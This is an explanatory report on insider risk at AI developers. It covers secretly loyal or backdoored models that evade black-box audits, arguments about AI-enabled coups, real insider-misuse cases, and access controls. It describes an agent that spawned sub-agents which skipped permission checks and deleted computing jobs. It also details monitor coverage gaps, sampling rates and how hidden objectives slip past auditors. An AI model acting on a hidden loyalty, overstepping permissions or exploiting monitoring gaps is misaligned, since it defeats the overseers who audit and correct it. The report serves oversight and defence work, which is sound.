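Nobody can find a political bias by reading a model's weights, as they could by reading a prompt. In 2024, Anthropic gave a harmless demonstration of changing a model's internals with Golden Gate Claude, a version of its chatbot. According to Platformer, researchers located the part of the model's internal activity that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified it. The model then worked the bridge into everything, and suggested that a user with ten dollars to spend drive across it and pay the toll. This change was easy to notice because the company had announced it and the result was absurd, but a mild, unannounced preference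 for one politician would be much harder to spot.

Retraining a model also takes more work than editing its prompt. An engineer has to prepare data, use expensive computers, and get the result through the company's tests. Each step gives colleagues a chance to notice something wrong, which offers some protection as long as other people are involved in the process.

The worst case is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. Under the definition in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a model has a secret loyalty if someone has intentionally caused it to advance the interests of a particular actor, called the principal, and nobody has disclosed this. If xAI's explanation is true, Grok 4's searches meet neither condition, because the company did not intend this and the searches were visible. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable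 Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) nevertheless mentions a released model that systematically consulted one individual's views, a description that fits Grok 4. Grok 4 is evidence that a model can defer to one person on political questions and still reach the public.

Secret loyalties vary in what triggers them and in what the model then does. The simplest kind would have one narrow trigger and one fixed action, such as praising a certain company when a certain word appears. With the most complex kind, the model would act like a competent spy, doing whatever it thinks will help its principal in any situation it judges relevant.

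### The argument about coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Rulers have always needed other people. A coup requires soldiers who obey, and a government needs civil servants, any of whom may refuse, resign or talk. AI systems able to replace those people would remove this check, and the paper describes three ways a leader could exploit that.

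A leader could have AI systems that are openly loyal to him. A head of state might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, or a company might replace its senior engineers with an AI that follows any legal instruction from management. That AI might follow an instruction to plant a hidden loyalty in the next model, since doing so could be unethical without being illegal.

The second way to abuse this power is to give models secret loyalties. The chief executive of an AI company could order its AI workforce to make the next generation of models loyal to him, and that generation could do the same to its successors. An army might eventually buy weapons that run on one of these models or were designed by one. The army's own inspection could come too late, because the models would have been loyal to him for years and could try to pass the tests.

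Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at hacking, weapons design or political strategy. The three dangers reinforce one another. For example, an openly obedient AI workforce could install secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the best models would make those loyalties harder for outsiders to detect.

### How much of the argument holds up?

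"AI-Enabled Coups" acknowledges that all this requires AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, and that an AI's loyalties, open or secret, matter for a coup mainly if governments and armies come to depend on such systems. The coup is therefore a forecast, though parts of the argument are easier to check.

The Grok edits, in which an owner disliked his product's opinions and had them changed, are a small precedent for open loyalty. But people still had to write the instructions, and other people found them and complained. The argument about open loyalty depends on AI replacing the employees who could refuse. That has begun only in a weak sense, with developers using their models heavily for coding and for producing training data, as Anthropic's staff do with its unreleased "Model 2".

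Armies and governments may limit abuse by insisting on AI that obeys the law, not just the leader. Forethought expects strong pressure for such AI, but argues that laws, orders and ethical norms often conflict, and that a war could rush a system into service before anyone had settled which should take priority. The protection depends largely on whether the designers decide in advance what the system should do when a leader insists that a doubtful order is legal. This may be hard, because soldiers and judges disagree about such cases too.

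The claim about secret loyalties has gained the most support since 2025. The 2025 paper said that models could be trained to deceive, but that the deception was basic and easy to discover, and that secretly putting a loyalty into a prominent model would be very difficult. Researchers have since built small models with hidden loyalties that outside testers mostly fail to find. They have not publicly demonstrated a loyalty that passes from one generation of models to the next, or one that a single insider planted in a leading commercial model against the company's controls. Both would be needed for a secret loyalty to reach the army in the way the paper describes.

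Secret loyalties pose a different problem for oversight than hidden goals that a model acquires by accident. When a model acquires a bad goal by accident, everyone at the company has reason to want it found. Somebody wants a secret loyalty to stay hidden, and that person may have influence over the tests. But a human plot also leaves evidence that an accident doesn't, such as messages, payments and accomplices who change their minds. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* takes up the objection that secret loyalties are only the old worry about AI with hidden goals.

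Staff at AI developers already have a modest form of exclusive access, since they use new models for weeks or months before the public does. Forethought expects this gap to matter far more once AI speeds up its own development, because models developed a few months apart could then differ greatly in ability. It also expects fewer leading developers, as costs rise or governments merge projects, and fewer people with full access at each one. These are predictions, and competition makes them less likely to come true. Forethought replies that having several equally capable companies would reduce the risk of a coup but not remove it.

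Forethought's main remedy is to share strong capabilities with more people. This would be dangerous for capabilities such as designing weapons, so Forethought proposes sharing those only with auditors, several branches of government and similar bodies, and having more than one of these bodies monitor how the capabilities are used.

Another doubt is that a chief executive powerful enough to plan a coup could presumably abolish the safeguards that stand in his way. Forethought accepts that he might, but answers that he could not cancel the terms of a government contract alone, and that abolishing a rule everyone considers sensible would attract attention. It adds that many people who would seize power if given the chance would never work for years to create that chance. This last point is plausible but hard to test, and it is a reason to put the rules in place early, while nobody has much to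 gain from breaking them.

Secret loyalties are worth worrying about even if the forecast about coups is wrong. A model that gave slightly worse advice to its owner's competitors, or described one candidate slightly more favorably, would be valuable to someone long before any army depended on it.

### Can auditors find a hidden loyalty?

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind of detection in March 2025. They trained a model to exploit errors in the software that scores a model's answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three teams could examine the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searches of the training data and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. The fourth team could only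 exchange messages with the model, as a customer would, and did not find the objective.

Four teams are a small sample, but the result suggests that access matters a great deal. Researchers at Anthropic later built another model with the same kind of objective, and it too withstood testing from outside. They found an internal feature connected with the objective, but without another contest between teams, they could not say whether the feature would have led an auditor to the answer.

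*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 56 models with hidden behaviors of 14 kinds, including secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. The models do not disclose these behaviors when asked directly, so an interview alone won't expose them. The researchers varied both how they implanted the behaviors and how they trained the models not to disclose them, which makes it less likely that an auditing method succeeds only because it suits one kind of training.

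The most direct evidence on loyalty to a person comes from *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026). The researchers trained open models of three sizes to encourage users toward extreme and harmful acts in favor of a particular politician, but only under narrow conditions. Otherwise the models behaved like normal assistants. The researchers then tested them with black-box audits, which examine a model's output but not its weights. In one method, the auditor writes the beginning of an answer and the model continues it. In another, an automated system called Petri probes the model.

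Auditors were also tested at five levels of prior knowledge. Those who did not know which politician to look for could hardly tell the disloyal models from ordinary ones. Knowing the name helped, but detection stayed low overall. This is a serious weakness because real auditors would seldom have a name to start from. The company's chief executive would be a sensible first guess.

Checking the training data worked better. Automated monitoring picked out the planted examples even when they were a small part of the data. As their share fell, the monitoring became less precise, but the loyalty persisted. The largest of these models had 32 billion parameters, which is small for a commercial chatbot in 2026, and the loyalty was the simplest kind. A broader loyalty might be easier to catch, because the model would act on it more often, or harder, because the model could choose when to act on it.

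Interpretability might reveal secret loyalties that talking to a model doesn't. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, posted on the forum LessWrong, describes the auditors' task as looking for signs that one person or organization has an unusual influence over the model's actions, compared with similar people or organizations. But loyalty may be difficult to tell from mere knowledge, because every model has learned a lot about famous people. Narrow loyalties may also leave fainter traces inside the model. Monitoring a disloyal model while it works can limit it to small, subtle acts, provided that the person who planted the loyalty couldn't also tamper with the monitor.

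Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, argues that defenders have structural advantages but still have work to do. He emphasizes preventing secret edits to weights, training data and training systems. A developer starts with a large advantage over an intruder because it holds the data and a history of every change. This advantage helps much less against the developer's own leaders, who may decide which records auditors see.

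Forethought wants independent auditors to have access to the model's internals, the training data, the training code and the history of changes to that code. If a company refuses, its own staff should carry out the deeper audit and outsiders a more limited one. Forethought also proposes security that senior executives can't bypass, for example by giving different teams control of different stages of training and requiring several people to approve sensitive access. A simpler measure is to compute a digital fingerprint of the weights as soon as training ends and keep copies in several safe places. If anyone changed the weights later, their fingerprint would no longer match the copies. This check would not detect a loyalty planted during training, because the weights would already contain it when the fingerprint was made.

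## How have insiders misused access to unreleased models and company secrets?

Insiders can profit from a model without changing it, because staff and contractors can use unreleased systems and may know launch dates, business plans and engineering designs that outsiders would pay for. Misuse of this access and knowledge is better documented publicly than snooping in users' chats, probably because the victim is usually the company, which can search its own logs and call the FBI.

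### Mythos Preview and the Discord group

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it limited access to eight named companies and about 40 other organizations because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. A private group on the chat service Discord was using it the same day. Bloomberg revealed this two weeks later, in a story that SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) summarizes. One member of the group reportedly worked for an outside firm that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group used that member's credentials and located the model with the help of details leaked from Mercor, a startup that recruits people to train AI.

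The contractor was an insider, but the others in the group apparently had no permission at all. The contractor's permission may not have covered Mythos Preview either, since the group had to guess where the model was. If so, the contractor shared access to Anthropic's systems, and the group used it to reach a model that the contractor's job did not include.

Bloomberg's source said the group used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity. The group reportedly stayed away from offensive tasks to avoid being noticed. The source also claimed the group could access other unreleased Anthropic models. The motive seems to have been curiosity. Tim Mackey of the security company Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing had in effect challenged people to break in.

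The group's use of the model became known because someone told a journalist and provided screenshots and a live demonstration as proof, so the access still worked two weeks after the announcement. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through one vendor's environment and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems.

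Anthropic does not seem to have published a separate report on the investigation, but its later account of the contractors who obtained an API key is probably about the same incident, since the outside tip in April and the two weeks of access match. Bloomberg described one contractor whose credentials a chat group used, while Anthropic blamed several contractors and a flaw. If both accounts are about one event, Anthropic found that borrowed credentials were only part of the problem.

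David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, thought a leak of Anthropic's Mythos model was bound to happen. He estimated that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). With that many people, a leak is likely even if each person is unlikely to share the model. If each of 3,000 people independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%. The leak came through a firm that evaluated models, which his estimate didn't include, so even more people could have caused it. Lindner also said that China must already have got in, but his only evidence was how easily this leak happened.

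### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Nine days later, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen and permanent US resident who had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), the complaint charges him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, and alleges that he had no authority to enter the room or attend meetings there.

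The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* reports from the complaint that the device was built on a small circuit board that sells for $24 on Amazon, although OpenAI called it sophisticated. Its owner had encrypted the memory card, and OpenAI recovered no files from the device.

The conference room had no camera in September, but cameras elsewhere in the offices showed Alfozan near it about half a dozen times that month. OpenAI says it used its own AI models to work out where the device came from and which employee planted it. It also put a camera in the room. On October 5, according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*, this camera filmed Alfozan looking behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found his wallet, his identification and a similar recorder.

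The complaint also alleges that Alfozan used an internal "productivity tool" to find out where executives and outside partners met, and to look up meeting rooms' capacities and calendars. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which draws on the Financial Times, identifies the tool as Codex, OpenAI's own AI agent. Prosecutors say he repeatedly asked it about OpenAI's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi state. After ministry officials visited on September 9, he allegedly looked for details of the meeting, including colleagues' messages about it.

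An employee may have a good reason to ask where a meeting is, so one such question would hardly look suspicious. But an AI tool that can search calendars and messages together lets an insider gather in minutes information that once required many separate lookups or an assistant willing to share it. An ordinary access log shows only that someone opened a calendar, but the AI tool can also leave a record of the insider's questions, which may help prosecutors prove a purpose.

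After the arrest, OpenAI dismissed Alfozan and said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The statement did not cover conversations in the conference room. In a filing of November 23, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of meetings or conversations at OpenAI. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) adds that someone had sorted the files by date, renamed them by content and uploaded at least a few to Dropbox. His phone held a photograph of a confidential document that appeared to set out terms for a partnership between OpenAI and another company.

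These findings are hard to reconcile with the original timeline. OpenAI dated the installation of the device to about September 28, two days before its discovery, but Antena 3 reports more than 160 hours of recordings made over three weeks. Either the device was there earlier than OpenAI thought, or other recorders made most of the recordings. Other recorders seem more likely, because prosecutors say his phone also contained pictures of at least one other hidden recorder.

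#### Was it spying?

Prosecutors have emphasized Alfozan's Saudi connections. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* describes WhatsApp messages in which a member of the royal family urged him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia. He agreed, but wanted to wait until he had full rights to his OpenAI stock. He had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for October 12, three days after his arrest. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that the Saudi consulate later offered to pay his whole bond.

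Alfozan has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. His lawyers say he has no special or covert ties to its government, had booked the trip before his planned parental leave, and was about to become a US citizen. They have portrayed him as an overcurious tinkerer. Prosecutors pointed to the electronic devices in his home, which his lawyers said monitored the cat's litter box, the heating and the water.

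If prosecutors have described the files correctly, the Saudi engineer in the OpenAI case catalogued dozens of his employer's meetings, which someone building a recorder as a hobby would have less reason to do. The theory that he spied for a government has a bigger weakness, because nobody has publicly shown that a Saudi official received a recording. In an October filing quoted in The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, prosecutors left his motive open, arguing that his conduct was criminal whether he wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government or both.

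A grand jury indicted Alfozan on October 27 for intercepting communications, but not for espionage or theft of trade secrets, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). In mid-November, prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that he had committed either offense or acted as a foreign agent. On November 24, Judge Alex Tse, who had refused bail in October, ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. Tse saw no "spy story" in the case as it then stood, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer, so further charges remain possible. The court has set his trial for January 20, 2027, though the defense plans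 to ask for a delay.

### Bets on company secrets

Insiders can also profit from secret information without passing it to anyone. On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 20 cents, the price implies roughly a 20% chance of the event. An employee who knows the event will happen can turn $20,000 into $100,000 at that price, as long as enough people bet against it.

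In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee after an internal investigation found that the employee had used confidential company information in connection with prediction markets. OpenAI also reminded its staff that they may not use such information for personal gain. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* summarizes the story. The reports do not name the employee or mention a criminal charge, and the size and subject of the bets are unknown.

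Other people may have done the same. Unusual Whales, a company that analyzes trading data, flagged 77 bets from 60 accounts that suggested inside knowledge of OpenAI, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser in 2025, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date.

This is suggestive, but it doesn't show how many employees were dishonest. One person can open several accounts, and business partners or journalists briefed in advance may also know a launch date. A search of old bets for suspicious winners will also find a few who were just lucky, though luck is a poor explanation for 13 new accounts in less than two days.

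The other case, at Google, led to criminal charges. In May 2026, federal prosecutors in New York accused Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer there since 2014, of using internal data to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket. Google publishes a list each December of the people for whom searches rose most during the year. According to the complaint, as described in *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), Spagnuolo watched the internal figures from October and changed his bets as they changed, first backing the rapper Kendrick Lamar and later the singer D4vd. He traded under the name AlphaRaccoon, and the FBI traced the account's cryptocurrency payments.

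Google put the employee on leave and called his bets a serious breach of its policies. It said he had found the figures with a tool available to all employees, so he needed no special access. Prosecutors charged him with wire fraud, money laundering and violating the Commodity Exchange Act, which regulates the kind of contract he used to place the bets. The charges had not been proved when the complaint became public.

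Prediction markets used to be more tolerant of this behavior. In 2025 Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, praised the incentive his site gave people to divulge information. Polymarket has since changed its rules to bar trading by anyone who may hold confidential information about an event or could influence its outcome.

The ban on betting by people who can influence the outcome is important at an AI developer because a launch date may depend on whether a safety team is satisfied with its tests. A tester who had bet on a June release would have a financial reason to approve the model in June, and one who had bet against it would have a reason to find another problem. Nobody has alleged that this happened at OpenAI. If it did, the tester would be misusing the power to release a model, not just leaking information, and the test report might look normal.

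### Linwei Ding's theft from Google

In the most serious proven case, Google software engineer Linwei (Leon) Ding uploaded confidential files to a personal account over about a year from May 2022. He worked on the supercomputing data centers where Google trains and runs large models. The files described Google's specialized chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. They did not include a finished model, but a competitor could have used them to build a system for training one.

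Prosecutors said in the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft* that, while still employed by Google, Ding was secretly working for two technology companies based in China, one of which he had founded. He also applied to a Chinese government talent program, which aims to attract skilled people. The Department of Justice says he wrote in his application that his company's product would help China to have computing infrastructure "on par with the international level".

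Google missed its best early chance to catch Ding. According to the indictment, it noticed in December 2023 that he had uploaded more files while he was in China. Ding told the company's investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files, but he did not mention the earlier uploads. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself as the chief executive of a startup at an investor conference in Beijing. It then cut off his access, searched his network activity and found a year of earlier uploads. Camera footage showed that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office door, which made it look as though he was at work in California.

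A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National In Relation To Alleged Plan* describes the expanded case of February 2025, with seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, a crime that requires a link to a foreign government. A San Francisco jury convicted him on all fourteen counts in January 2026. Each theft count carries up to 10 years in prison and each espionage count up to 15, though federal judges usually impose far less than the combined maximum.

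The US Department of Justice announced a case similar to Ding's in *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. Prosecutors allege that three engineers conspired to take secrets from Google and other firms and sent confidential data to unauthorized locations, including Iran. The announcement does not link the secrets to AI.

Anthropic could end the contractors' use of Mythos Preview by canceling a key. Google has no comparable remedy for copied files, because it can't prove that every copy is gone. Stolen model weights would pose the same problem, and the thief could also run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring.

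### Who noticed, and how long it took

The cases came to light in very different ways, and the delays ranged from days to more than a year and a half.

| Case | Who noticed | Time from the first known act |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview group | A source who went to Bloomberg | About two weeks |
| Recorder at OpenAI | OpenAI staff, reportedly in a routine check | About two days from the alleged installation, or three weeks from the first alleged recordings |
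| Bets by an OpenAI employee | OpenAI, in an internal investigation | Not public |
| Bets by a Google engineer | Not public; the FBI traced the payments | At most eight months, from the first alleged bets to the charges |
| Ding's uploads | Google, after it learned of his talk in Beijing | About 19 months |

Ding's case is the most instructive about logs. Google had a record of his uploads long before anyone searched it, and even after a suspicious upload in December 2023, it did not search back far enough. OpenAI was faster, but it found a physical object that an employee could pick up. An audit log helps to reconstruct what a suspect did, but it is much less useful for finding the suspect unless a person or program is looking for the right pattern.

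The insiders who were caught had left unusually good evidence. Spagnuolo allegedly bet on a market whose payments anyone can trace, Ding spoke on stage as the head of a second company, and somebody showed off the Mythos access to a reporter. An employee who remembers a launch date and mentions it to a friend leaves no such evidence.

The known cases can't be turned into a rate of misuse because nobody knows what share of incidents companies detect and disclose. If the share is half, the five known cases imply about ten in total, but if it is one in a hundred, they imply about 500. Some of the five are also unproved, so the count could shrink.

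There is also no sensible number of people to use as the denominator for a rate of misuse. About 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms, but far fewer can copy a model's weights, and a rate that combined the two groups would not be accurate for either. The sample of known cases is further skewed because some cases are more likely to become public than others. A prosecutor is likely to announce a case with a foreign connection, but a company can dismiss someone quietly, as OpenAI might have done with the employee who placed bets if Wired had not found out.

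All five cases involve employees or contractors acting against the company's interests, and none involves an executive who used the same access to benefit the company or themselves. The lack of such cases is weak evidence that executives behave better, because the people who would have to report them to the FBI usually work for them.

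## What access controls exist, and how much do they stop?

Access controls determine which insiders can use an oversight power, and record how they use it. AI developers combine several kinds because every control has gaps. Many of the known gaps are Anthropic's, largely because it publishes more than its competitors. The Next Web found that no rival had released anything comparable about failures in its own safeguards. Other developers may have worse gaps that outsiders don't know about.

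### Vetting staff and contractors

Vetting means checking people's backgrounds before giving them access, to keep out anyone who wants the job in order to misuse that access. How well it works is unclear. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, call personnel security, the wider practice of making sure that trusted people are and remain trustworthy, an immature field in which many customary practices have little evidence behind them. They think the most dangerous insiders are those whom a foreign intelligence service or criminal group recruits and directs. The recruiter may approach an employee years after the background check, so passing it proves little. Delaney and colleagues concede that even world-class vetting can't remove the risk, because foreign agents are hard to catch.

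Contractors may get weaker checks. Vendors vetted about 50,000 people for Anthropic's human feedback platforms, and many of those vendors could not have screened out someone with basic technical training who wanted to make a weapon. Anthropic has acknowledged that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of them. A job as a red-teamer, someone paid to provoke dangerous answers so that the company can prevent them, would have given that person enough access.

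This weakens the reassuring result of Anthropic's later review of the chats on those platforms. A model checked everything that people had typed and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises, which left 62. Staff read all 62, but only a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. If five of the 378 had come from someone using a red-teaming job as cover, the sample had about a one in three chance of including at least one of them.

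Separate rules for contractors can partly make up for thin vetting. Most of the 50,000 contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Those who only rate a fixed set of answers don't need that freedom, and the developer should lose little by removing it. Red-teamers do need it, so the developer should probably vet them itself and read more of what they type. Anthropic also requires outside partners to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

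A quick response is less valuable if detection is slow. Within 90 minutes of learning about contractors who had obtained an API key, Anthropic cut them off, but by then the route they used had been open for several weeks.

### Least privilege and the warnings at OpenAI

Least privilege, the rule that people get only the access their jobs need, is the main defense against curiosity and opportunism. An engineer who works on billing can't browse users' chats if her account doesn't have access to them. In October 2024, Anthropic published plans to apply the rule through several levels of clearance, separate permissions for each role, and research tools that let people work with a model without direct access to its weights.

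OpenAI seems to have given its own staff much broader access. Five people familiar with the company told Reuters, in a story The Indian Express carried in November 2026, that employees had raised concerns about lax security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, including with top leaders and the board. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access to the code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The company also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Some of the employees who raised concerns came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

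In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some board members later that year, after a hacker took details of GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. That makes the break-in less serious, but it supports the memo's complaint about security, because it means every employee could read those details too.

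OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against both insiders and outside attackers. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights. It also said it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools, which three of the sources said it had not done before.

The reply and the complaints may both be accurate, since they partly describe different years. But events in 2026 suggest that the warnings had substance. In July, researchers from the security company Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached internal systems, including the shared repository. In August, according to one source, the executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve security,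 which suggests that the company was not satisfied with its defenses. OpenAI told Reuters that it was planning its next "internal security sprint". Part of the urgency comes from AI agents, which can quickly search the shared repository, whose size and complexity once gave it some protection.

Restricting information also reduces the number of colleagues who can notice a problem. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires the company to show its complete risk reports to at least 200 employees. It previously had to show them to everyone with regular clearance, who now get a minimally redacted version. The change makes leaks less likely, but fewer employees can tell whether the public version omits something important.

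### Temporary access with a stated reason

Least privilege does little to stop a reviewer from opening her former husband's conversation, because her job requires access to the system that contains it. A developer can instead require her to give a reason each time and make her access expire. Anthropic planned something similar for model weights in 2024. An employee would have to confirm the request with a hardware security key, justify it and get a colleague's approval. The employee would then receive temporary access with the fewest permissions needed.

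By February 2026 the company also required holders of privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour. This helps mainly against a thief with a stolen password or session, since the account's holder can log in again.

Requiring employees to give a reason for access is useful even though a dishonest employee can invent one, because an ordinary log doesn't record reasons. If a reviewer has to enter the number of the alert she is investigating, a false entry is easy to check and becomes evidence of an improper purpose.

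### A second person's approval

Under multi-party authorization, nobody can complete a sensitive action alone. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that access to model weights and other sensitive resources requires a second employee's approval. This is a good defense against a lone wrongdoer, but it is easy to overestimate how much protection it provides.

Misuse can get past a two-person approval rule even when the second person is honest, because they may be busy, trust their colleague and approve without looking closely. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 would misuse a certain power, and that approvers let through 30% of requests in this way. The probability of misuse is then 1/1,000 × 0.3, or 3 in 10,000. That is 300 times the probability if misuse required two dishonest employees, paired by chance (1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million).

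In a company of 5,000 people, five would try, and on average 1.5 would succeed with their first request. If each could ask three colleagues in turn, the chance of at least one approval would rise from 30% to about 66% (1 − 0.7³), and on average more than three of the five would succeed. The system should therefore record refusals and show them to the next approver.

The 30% is invented, but a high figure is plausible. Anthropic's staff often have to approve an AI agent's commands before they run. The company judged this review to be weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because nearly all the commands are harmless and people stop being careful. Most requests from colleagues are harmless too, so approvers may become careless in the same way. A developer could measure its own figure by occasionally sending approvers an improper request as a test.

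When both employees answer to the executive who wants the access, the figure may be close to 100%. An approver from another part of the company would help somewhat, and one outside the company would help more.

### Review of changes to prompts, code and training

A developer can require a second person to read each change to a prompt or to code before it takes effect, which protects against slanted prompts and hidden flaws in code. xAI had a review process when someone edited Grok's prompt in May 2025, but that person got around it. Software that blocks unreviewed changes is therefore safer than a rule telling staff to seek review. Developers need an exception for emergencies, because a harmful prompt may need fixing at night, but using the exception can alert several people at once and trigger a review the next morning.

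Reviewers also have more to read now that Claude writes a large majority of the code Anthropic adds to its production systems. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose what proportion of changes to their training systems a human expert reviews, and how.

Training data is harder to review than a prompt because there is so much of it. Anthropic used to check a representative sample of the data and rewards from the later part of training against Claude's constitution. In the October 2026 update of its safety roadmap, Anthropic said it no longer does so routinely, because the check had found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching. That is a sensible reason to stop checking for common errors, but a weaker reason to stop checking for secret loyalties, because attempts to plant one would be rare and even a perfect check would find nothing in most years.

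Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether its systems' answers come from a particular set of weights. It could expose an insider who secretly swapped in an altered model but, like a fingerprint of the weights, would miss tampering already present in that set.

### Audit logs

An audit log is reliable only if the people it records can't edit it. The usual safeguard is to copy each entry immediately to a separate system that other staff control, though this doesn't help with activity that was never logged.

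ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes such a gap. An employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic found out because of the damage. It believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record that could confirm this. If the employee had wanted the jobs deleted, the company would have been equally unable to prove it. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still does not cover all employees.

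Some gaps in monitoring exist for good reasons. In February 2026, the monitor for Anthropic's own coding agent covered more than 90% of employees. Some of the remaining employees had opted out because they used the agent on users' data, and the monitor could not yet protect those users' privacy. The monitor therefore did not cover some of the people with the most opportunity to snoop.

### Anomaly detection

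Anomaly detection software searches logs for unusual behavior, such as a reviewer opening the same account forty times. It could in principle have caught Linwei Ding's uploads at Google much earlier. But few employees intend misuse, so even an accurate monitor mostly flags innocent people.

Suppose that 5 of a company's 5,000 staff intend misuse, and a monitor flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else. That gives about 4.5 correct flags and 50 false alarms. Only about 8% of the flagged people intended misuse, so an investigator who treated a flag as proof would usually be wrong.

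Lowering the false alarm rate would help much more than raising the detection rate. If the monitor caught all five, the share of correct flags would still be only 9%. If it kept the 90% detection rate but flagged one innocent person in 1,000 instead of one in 100, the share would rise to 47%. Bait is useful because it causes few false alarms. Anthropic planned in 2024 to plant fake model weights on its systems. Nobody needs them for their work, so an attempt to open them is much stronger evidence of misuse than an unusual working hour.

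Every alarm also takes time to investigate. Anthropic has published figures for monitors that check its AI agents, but not for surveillance of its staff. In February 2026, one of these monitors raised about 10,000 alarms a week. Other software filtered and summarized them, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. By August, researchers were reviewing about 50 cases a week.

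These monitors also skip much of the traffic. According to ai.rud.is, one monitor checked a quarter of the consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model used tools, and 0.02% of the rest. If a monitor samples 0.2% of traffic at random and an employee misuses a model ten times, the chance that it checks at least one of those uses is about 2%, rising to 18% after 100 times.

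The commentator thezvi (2026) doubts in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic would notice serious misbehavior by its models. Anthropic found the three break-ins it disclosed in July 2026 only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records. By then, models had had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times. An employee who misused their access carefully would presumably be harder to notice than a model attacking a website.

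### Checking the reviewers

Someone also has to check the people who read the conversations and run the monitors. A separate team could re-examine a random sample of their decisions, including decisions to do nothing, without knowing who made them. It could also compare the accounts each reviewer opened with the alerts that reviewer received.

Outsiders can test the monitoring. David Rein of METR spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. He found several new weaknesses in that time, and an employee with a grudge might have much longer to look. Anthropic had fixed only some of the weaknesses by August.

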